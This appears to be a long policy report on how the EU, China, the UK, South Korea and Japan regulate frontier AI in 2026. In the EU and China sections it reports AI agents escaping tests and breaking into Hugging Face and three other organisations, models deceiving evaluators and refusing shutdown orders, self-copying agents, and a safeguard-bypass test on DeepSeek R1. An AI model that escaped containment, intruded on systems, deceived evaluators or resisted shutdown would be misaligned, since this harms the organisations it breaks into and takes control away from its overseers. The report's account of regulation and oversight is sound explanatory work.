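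*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's AI business signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta signed none of it and said in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

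Signing the Code changes how a company shows that it meets its duties, but not the duties themselves. Under Article 55, a company that has not signed must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", so Meta has to persuade the Commission that its own method is good enough. Signing does not give a company immunity. The Act reserves the stronger legal protection, a presumption of conformity, for companies that follow official European standards, to the extent that those standards cover the duties.

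### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

In the spring of 2026, European officials, much like the American testing centre, relied on developers to give them access to models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cyber model, but that the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company. The Commission can now compel developers to give it access.

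| Power | Legal basis | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Article 91 | Demand documents and other evidence of compliance |
| Model evaluation | Article 92 | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts |
| Corrective measures | Article 93 | Order safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Interim measures | Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | In urgent cases, keep a model off the market before opening proceedings |
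| Fines | Article 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The rules on access are unusually thorough. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets officials demand a model's source code, its weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. They can ask for all the access that the company's own employees have, and more. They can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Otherwise, the company could watch the tests and might learn how to pass them.

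The same regulation protects developers. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether that person had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous twelve months, and the developer can object to the choice. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The Commission generally has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine.

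An investigation usually starts with an information request. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that companies can be fined for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. A business that builds on someone else's model can also file a complaint, which may give the Office grounds to investigate.

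The Office may not have enough specialists. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies and had launched a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, it may struggle to use its right to a model's weights, because thieves would target a regulator that stored them badly.

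A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Office to systemic risks and advise it on which models belong in the strictest class. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss loss-of-control incidents and AI systems that improve themselves.

### Enforcement so far

The first case came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

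In late August the Commission sent its first formal information requests under the Act. Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, though Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Nemko Digital notes that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

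*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily supplied documents about the hacks, but the AI Office found them insufficient. On 6 November the Office sent both companies more specific questions. Virkkunen told ECO that the Office wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. She said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that Brussels had learned of some from the press and that developers did not always know what their agents were doing. If she is right, even honest companies will leave some incidents unreported, despite a duty to report them.

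The Commission received answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing the replies.

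A formal case would have to deal with Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* takes this to mean that the Act regulates only models on the EU market, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think the exemption puts the summer's tests outside the AI Office's authority. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so it fits an agent's accidental escape poorly.

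The Commission's best reply is that Article 55 requires companies to manage risks from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources described the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is strongest for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it, because the exemption ends at release, and weaker for one that no customer has ever used. Companies also use unreleased models internally, for example to write code. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read Article 2 as covering such use, along with the objections to them. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether Article 2 does cover it, and if the Court sides with the developers, the Act will not apply to models at some of their most dangerous stages.

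### The 2026 Omnibus and the role of member states

In July 2026, the EU adopted a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the package postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual explicit images, starting 2 December 2026.

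The Omnibus left the duties for models with systemic risk in place and did not postpone their enforcement, although it gave companies that sell recruitment software more time to comply with their own duties.

Member state authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, which are finished products such as a hospital's diagnostic tool. The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. Mondaq explains that it also supervises systems that a developer builds on its own model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect a company's premises when it supervises those systems, but not when it supervises models themselves.

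The laws can overlap, as they do for ChatGPT. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online safety. OpenAI must therefore answer to the Commission for illegal content in the service under that law and for systemic risk in the underlying model under the AI Act.

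National security stays with the member states. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the AI Office can examine the cyber capabilities of a model on general sale but cannot supervise a secret system that France's intelligence services use. National governments also hold most of the intelligence about who might misuse a model, and the Commission, which has no spy agency, depends on what they choose to share.

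### Do EU rules spread abroad?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread to the rest of the world. Companies may apply an EU rule everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more than meeting the stricter standard. Foreign legislatures may also copy the rule.

Frontier models look like good candidates for the first mechanism. As with the strictest American state, a demanding rule in one place can protect people elsewhere. If a developer runs an extra biological test to satisfy Brussels, users in Brazil benefit too. Most of the leading American developers signed the Code, and their safety frameworks cover all their customers. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published such frameworks in 2023, before the Act became law. The Code brought this voluntary practice closer to an obligation, which is a real change, but the standard came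 from the companies at least as much as from Brussels.

Companies can also limit their compliance to Europe. A developer can show a chatbot's warning label only to European users, or withhold a feature from them while selling it elsewhere. Rules about how a company trains and tests a model are therefore more likely to have effects outside Europe than rules about what users see.

There is little evidence that other legislatures have copied the EU's rules. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University compared American, EU and Saudi rules and found that they differ in scope, legal force and enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. California, like the EU, has imposed binding duties, but its law gives no agency the AI Office's powers over models. Fewer than 30% of the countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed had relatively stable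 arrangements for mitigating risk and controlling deployment.

The United States is also pushing back against EU regulation. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A smaller country considering its own version of the AI Act can expect similar pressure and would have a much smaller market to bargain with. So far the evidence supports a modest Brussels effect on how large developers document their safety work, and little effect on the laws other countries pass.

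### Do the rules hold Europe back?

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to pause key parts of the Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were putting European firms at a disadvantage. A start-up has to pay lawyers and evaluators from a much smaller budget than Google's, and European customers lose out if American developers release products in Europe late or not at all. In 2024 Meta kept an image-processing model out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

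The companies had a strong case on the high-risk rules, and the Omnibus gave them much of what they wanted. Their complaint applies less well to the frontier duties, which fall on the few developers that can afford to train the largest models, most of them American or Chinese. A European start-up that builds an app on someone else's model does not take on the model developer's duties under Article 55. It may even benefit, because the developer must give it documentation that it could not have demanded on its own. Mistral, the most prominent European developer, signed the Code weeks after its chief executive had asked for the pause.

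Delayed releases are harder to dismiss, but regulation is only one of several causes. Meta's 2024 decision had more to do with data protection law than with the AI Act. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners because of what the model could do. In June 2026, the American government restricted foreign access to two other Anthropic models. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it took the models offline for all users, including Europeans, for 18 days, as Biometric Update reports.

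## How does China regulate advanced AI risk?

China requires companies to pass a government review before they offer most chatbots to the public, and neither the US government nor the EU has the power to require this. The review mainly covers the content a service generates and how it handles data. In frameworks and policy guidelines, Chinese officials have warned that humans could lose control of AI, but none of the main binding rules requires developers to test for this risk.

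### Who makes the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on AI and usually issues rules jointly with other agencies. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecoms and manufacturing, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans industrial policy. Under the 2022 provisions on deep synthesis, which cover AI-generated media, for example, the CAC coordinates while the telecoms and police authorities supervise companies within their own fields.

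The science ministry influences AI research through ethics review. Rules from 2023 require outside experts to conduct a second review of research on highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at stake. In April 2026, ten government departments added ethics-review measures specifically for AI. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 et al., 2026), a briefing by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describes these measures as turning abstract principles into procedures that others can check. Unlike most Chinese AI rules, ethics review can apply to a project before any product exists.

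No single statute sets out all these powers. China has instead added AI provisions to existing laws, according to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025). The State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster work on AI legislation in its 2026 plan, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, and legal scholars have circulated their own draft laws.

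### What a company does before launch

Under China's 2023 generative AI measures, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials interpret this category broadly enough to cover most public chatbots.

The company first tests the model itself, following a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion and discrimination to breaches of trade secrets. Human reviewers check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, and 90% of them must be acceptable. The company uses a separate set of questions to check that the model refuses what it should. It sends the results to the provincial cyberspace office, which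 can run its own tests before passing the application to the CAC. The CAC publishes lists of services that have completed the process but not their test results.

Companies are not legally required to use TC260's question bank, but a company that ignored it would struggle to pass the review. In its 2024 document, the committee also urged providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons. It set no passing score for these dangers, so a company could pass the review without measuring them.

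Penalties are milder than the CAC first proposed. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the final measures dropped the draft's fines and officials' power to end a service. Officials generally seek correction first, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious. They can still impose fines under other laws.

Article 2 of *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) leaves the largest gap for frontier safety. It exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering a service to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and run it internally for months without triggering the review. The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for research before release. The Chinese measures regulate services, so they are also poorly suited to model weights published for download.

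### Which provisions on loss of control are binding?

| Instrument | Legal force | What it covers on severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, August 2023 | Binding ministerial order | Content that endangers national security; no specific duty on loss of control |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Binding statute | State support for AI risk monitoring; general duties to protect networks |
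| Human-like interaction measures, July 2026 | Binding ministerial order | Emotional dependence, manipulation and harm to minors |
| Opinions on AI agents, May 2026 | Policy guidance | Loss of control over agents' behaviour, and tools to stop it |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) | Voluntary guidance | Loss of control, weapons misuse and many other risks |

The Cybersecurity Law is the strongest instrument in the table but requires little of developers. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. These duties fall on the state, so a company doesn't breach Article 20 by skipping a dangerous-capability test. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, interprets the clause as a sign of continued policy attention in its newsletter *AI Safety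 in China #23*.

If an AI agent broke into a power company because its operator had neglected network security, regulators could punish the operator under the law's older duties without proving anything about AI. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) lists higher fines for sufficiently grave consequences, up to 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million) for operators of critical infrastructure and 2 million yuan for other network operators. The amended law also applies to conduct abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity. Separate rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators at most four hours to report a relatively major incident.

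The July 2026 measures regulate services that imitate a person's character and way of thinking to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. They apply only to services offered to the public in China, according to a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026). Companies may not offer minors virtual partners, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The measures would cover an AI companion that persuades a teenager to cut off her friends, but not a coding agent that copies itself to another server.

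The guidelines on agents address the coding agent more directly. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official names privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control" as risks of agents with high autonomy and wide permissions. The guidelines, which the newsletter Sinocism published in Chinese and English, call for tools that can detect, interrupt and block an agent's improper behaviour and restore normal operation. They also support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security. The guidelines contain no penalties, but parts of them will become enforceable if regulators issue those standards. They serve a national plan to raise the use of agents and similar applications above 70% by 2027.

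### The yearly safety frameworks

The AI Safety Governance Framework contains China's most detailed official thinking about severe AI risk. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued the first version in 2024 and has revised it every September. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the Cyberspace Administration of China uses these updates to keep its influence over AI governance while avoiding new binding laws.

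Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, added a principle on preventing loss of control. In China Daily, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" and linked it to humanity's long-term survival. The framework also introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the level depends on where a system operates, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. A modest model running a hospital could therefore rank above a stronger one used by only a few researchers, which would not happen under a compute threshold.

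The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, stresses that the framework isn't binding but could preview later standards and perhaps regulations. It finds the proposed mitigations less convincing than the description of the risks. Naming self-replication as a danger doesn't specify which result should make a laboratory stop training.

TC260 replaced this version with Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies drafted it under the CAC's guidance. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, the new version treats agents and physical robots as separate categories of risk and discusses models that deceived evaluators or refused shutdown orders. It recommends giving each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, asking a person to approve high-risk actions, and cancelling the agent's credentials when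 its work ends. An auditor could check these controls, so they would be easier to turn into a standard than the first framework's broad principles.

### Several safety bodies, but no single institute

A foreign government looking for China's equivalent of the British or American testing institute finds at least three candidates.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), led by the computer scientist Zeng Yi, works mostly on research and policy advice. It co-led the 24-country study by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

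The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of leading institutions. They presented it at the Paris summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers the launch. The association gives foreigners a point of contact, but its members keep their own staff, budgets and political sponsors.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, has China's clearest technical programme for frontier AI risk. It published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025, and version 2.0 followed in July 2026. Under the original framework, developers set two kinds of limit. A "yellow line" is an early warning that the developer should strengthen safeguards, while a "red line" marks a danger that the developer must not accept. To assess the risk of cyberattacks, for example,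 a developer would work out how an attack could happen, test whether the model could carry out the steps, and compare the results with both lines before deciding whether to release the model. In the laboratory's first tests, no model crossed a red line, but some crossed yellow lines for persuasion and other risks. The framework is voluntary, so companies face no penalty for ignoring a red line.

The state also has capable testers. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs TC260's new AI safety group. Its vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency centre, a police research institute, a national security-evaluation centre, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

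China has no single body with a clear mandate largely because several ministries already have laboratories, and each would lose influence if another ministry's institute became the official tester of frontier models. No AI law requires a choice between them. The CAC can also draw on all of them for its reviews, so it has less need for a new institute than the US Commerce Department had in 2023.

Dispersed testing has some advantages, since police researchers understand fraud and telecoms engineers know how networks fail. A January 2026 TC260 draft guide on AI application safety had contributors from the health, education and transport administrations, as well as Huawei, Alibaba and two large banks. But dispersed testing also makes it harder to tell who must act on an alarming result. Zhou has called for ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, and a foreign partner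 would first need to know which Chinese body's result counts.

### What Chinese developers promise and do

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety work. IThome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reports that a revised framework in July 2025 added international cooperation and preventing frontier risks. CAICT pledged to promote the framework through disclosure and testing. Zhipu AI, now known abroad as Z.ai, had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.

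The promises are broad, and outside tests have found weak safeguards. In September 2025 the American testing centre reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American comparison models. The centre belongs to a government that competes with China, so other evidence is important, and Chinese evaluators have found similar faults. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, most of the coding models CAICT tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. CAICT also treated loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

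Concordia AI runs a separate platform that monitors leading models from China and abroad, and lists the results in *AI Safety in China*. In May 2026, the results showed that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. These findings aren't specific to Chinese companies, but those companies release many of their best models as open weights, which makes weak safeguards harder to fix.

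Z.ai faced this problem in August 2026 with GLM-5.3. The company claimed that the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a major cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then delayed publishing the weights because of the cyber risk. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. The delay is better evidence of caution than a signature on a pledge, because the company had to give something up. However, it only allows time for repairs, and no Chinese rule clearly required it.

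Open weights have also helped defenders. Hugging Face used Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate the July breach by OpenAI's agents after safeguards prevented American models from helping.

### Beijing's position on global governance

China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative holds that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that obstruct other countries' progress. China wants the United Nations to play the main role in international AI governance because every government has a seat there, while rich countries dominate the G7 and the network of safety institutes.

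China treats access to AI as part of AI governance. In July 2026, its development commission and other departments published an action plan for international cooperation in eight areas. These include affordable computing power, open-source sharing, training, common standards and safety, according to the weekly digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026). A government with no frontier developer may care more about getting a useful medical model than about a treaty on self-improving AI, and China's offer covers both. China also hosts the new World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

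President Xi Jinping spoke about loss of control at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. The *Forum* of Stanford University's DigiChina project identified this as his first known reference to that risk specifically from AI. On 15 September, reporters asked the Foreign Ministry about calls from prominent figures in the American AI industry for slower progress. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He put equal emphasis on development and security and did not endorse a slowdown, which would be hard to reconcile with the 70% adoption target.

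Chinese distrust of calls for a pause stems from American efforts to stay ahead in AI. In May 2026, Anthropic argued for using chip export controls to stop Chinese laboratories from catching up with American ones. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University, describes Washington's policy as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Anyone who accepts that reading will suspect that a pause would keep China in second place. Beijing has nevertheless agreed to talks with Washington on AI.

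Some Chinese experts go further than their government. The study by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh advises caution in research that could lead to artificial superintelligence until developers have established adequate safety and control. It does not represent any country's official position.

### The main criticism and the Chinese reply

Critics abroad argue that Beijing often means political control when it talks about "controllable" AI. Framework 3.0 partly supports this view, since OhmyNews reports that it covers threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare" as well as models that resist shutdown. The framework also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies. DigiChina's contributors doubt that Xi meant the alignment problems that worry safety researchers, and suggest that "controllable" can refer to cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

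Chinese officials reply that a government has to manage both the "inherent" risks of AI, which come from the technology, and the "secondary" risks, which come from its effects on society. This is a fair reason to list a broad range of risks, but it doesn't explain why the binding rules define forbidden content so much more precisely than dangerous capabilities.

American officials also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models. A White House memorandum in spring 2026 alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to train Chinese systems on the outputs of American ones. A laboratory that copies a model's abilities this way may not copy its safeguards. The Fudan analysis describes the accusation as part of a wider American effort to stop China from catching up. It also notes that Chinese companies have made real advances in engineering and efficiency, which could be true even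 if the accusation is correct.

The Chinese complaint about technology blocs has become easier to support. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) that export controls and zero-sum thinking leave countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety. In August 2026 Semafor relayed a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose between the American and Chinese camps. But Beijing also restricts the flow of AI. In April it blocked a foreign company's purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents. By late October it had introduced new export controls on AI, though Concordia AI expects these controls to leave room for open-weight releases.

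## How do the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and other countries prepare?

Most governments have no leading frontier developer in their country. They can train their own experts to test models, pass laws for models sold to their citizens, or use assets such as customers, data centres and chip factories to bargain. They can also rely on an ally that has the developers, usually the United States. The risk of doing so became clear in June 2026, when American export restrictions cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their governments to act.

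Most countries combine these approaches. The United Kingdom has invested most heavily in testing, South Korea has passed a binding law, and Japan has a law that promotes AI and leaves safety largely to guidance.

### Britain's testing institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before public release and advises the British and allied governments on what it finds. It reports a budget of about £66 million a year. A Cabinet Office spokesperson called it the best-funded institute of its kind, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The claim is plausible, since Congress set aside at most $10 million for the American equivalent in 2024.

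AISI also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems behave as intended. The project has more than £27 million for about 60 projects, according to the government's announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this. The money pays for research, not AISI's tests, but a public tester that raises funds from a company it evaluates needs to keep fundraising and evaluation well apart.

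In April 2026 the institute showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments asked to learn from the institute's methods, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

AISI gets models through voluntary agreements with developers, so it can't test new models if developers withhold them. In September 2026, news reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that Anthropic had told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's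 Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. He also said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Britain is also preparing for attacks it cannot prevent. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that a central monitoring service has helped cut the time departments take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, and that officials using frontier AI found more than 400 software flaws in public systems. In late November an attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI, although investigators had not established who was responsible.

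The autumn budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The release does not specify how much of this will go to AISI.

### The delayed British bill

In 2024 the Labour government promised to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. Shortly before Burnham became prime minister in July, Manthorpe reported that AI was not a priority for him. But Burnham soon dissolved the science department, gave Narayan the first Cabinet-level post for AI, and placed AISI under a taskforce that reports to the prime minister, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026).

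On 14 September, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for AI legislation. British law applies to AI mainly when it is used, so users bear more responsibility than developers. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says that regulators cannot test a system before release or block one that poses an unacceptable risk, and that AISI has no statutory power. The committee wants a single AI regulator and a law whose duties increase with risk. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026) explains that the proposed prohibitions would also cover developing very powerful systems, such as artificial superintelligence, with the details to follow a public consultation.

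In February, by contrast, existing regulators who testified had told the committee that they lacked money more than legal powers. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI. The equality regulator's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair said amounts to a 35% cut. The regulators preferred a coordinating body to one super-regulator, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Their evidence is persuasive on discrimination, where the Equality Act already applies, but less relevant to a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because more money would not give any of them the power to stop the model's release.

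The government has instead turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament. The bill would bring data centres under cyber security rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan announced plans to amend it to deal with loss of control and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained no timetable and "no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She warned that only victims might have to report incidents. In that case, if an agent escaped from a company's test and disabled a hospital's records, the hospital would have to report the attack but the developer might not have to.

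In September, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, introduced a private member's bill that goes much further. The bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or circumvent human authorities. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill lacks government support, and such bills rarely become law without it.

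### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain will chair the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would use the presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). On 30 November he gave the planned agreement a name, the Manchester Compact, and set out four aims:

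- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Manchester summit is not until 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long. AISI had just told him there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord* (2026).

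The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is a clear advantage over a smaller coalition. But it works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text.

Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles for each country to apply, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). But in 2008 every member had a banking regulator with legal powers, and few now have an equivalent for frontier AI. Britain itself would need a new law to make developers comply with the compact.

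Separately, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December at a reception attended by executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Under the principles, developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles are not intended to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

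### South Korea's binding law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of this general law concerns everyday AI. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and it sets extra duties for companies with "high-impact" systems in fields such as healthcare, energy and hiring.

The Act also sets safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. A presidential decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure, and adds conditions about how advanced the model is and how seriously it could affect people. When the Act took effect, officials said no existing model met all the conditions, so the strictest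 duties may not have applied to any developer at first.

The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is very little for a large developer. If a company skips a risk assessment, the ministry must first order it to comply and can fine it only if it disobeys. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

The law is still useful to the ministry. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea, whom officials can question and serve with orders. The Act also gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis, which Britain's much larger institute lacks. Parliament can raise the fines later without writing the duties from scratch.

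### Japan's promotional law

Japan's AI law, fully in force since September 2025, is meant mainly to increase AI research and use. It created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national AI plan. The government can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and advise or guide the company responsible. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the law sets no fines for those that don't.

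The details are in the AI Guidelines for Business, which the economy ministry updated to version 1.2 in March 2026. Guidelines can work well on Japanese companies that deal with ministries every year and want their goodwill, but a foreign developer with few staff in Tokyo has less reason to follow them. In January 2026, after users had made X's Grok chatbot produce sexualised images of real people, the Japanese government asked X to improve its safeguards, while Britain's online safety regulator opened an investigation that could end in a large fine.

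Japan has had an AI safety institute since February 2024. It publishes guidance on evaluation and red teaming (adversarial testing). Like its British counterpart, it depends on developers' cooperation.

### Canada, India, Singapore and Australia

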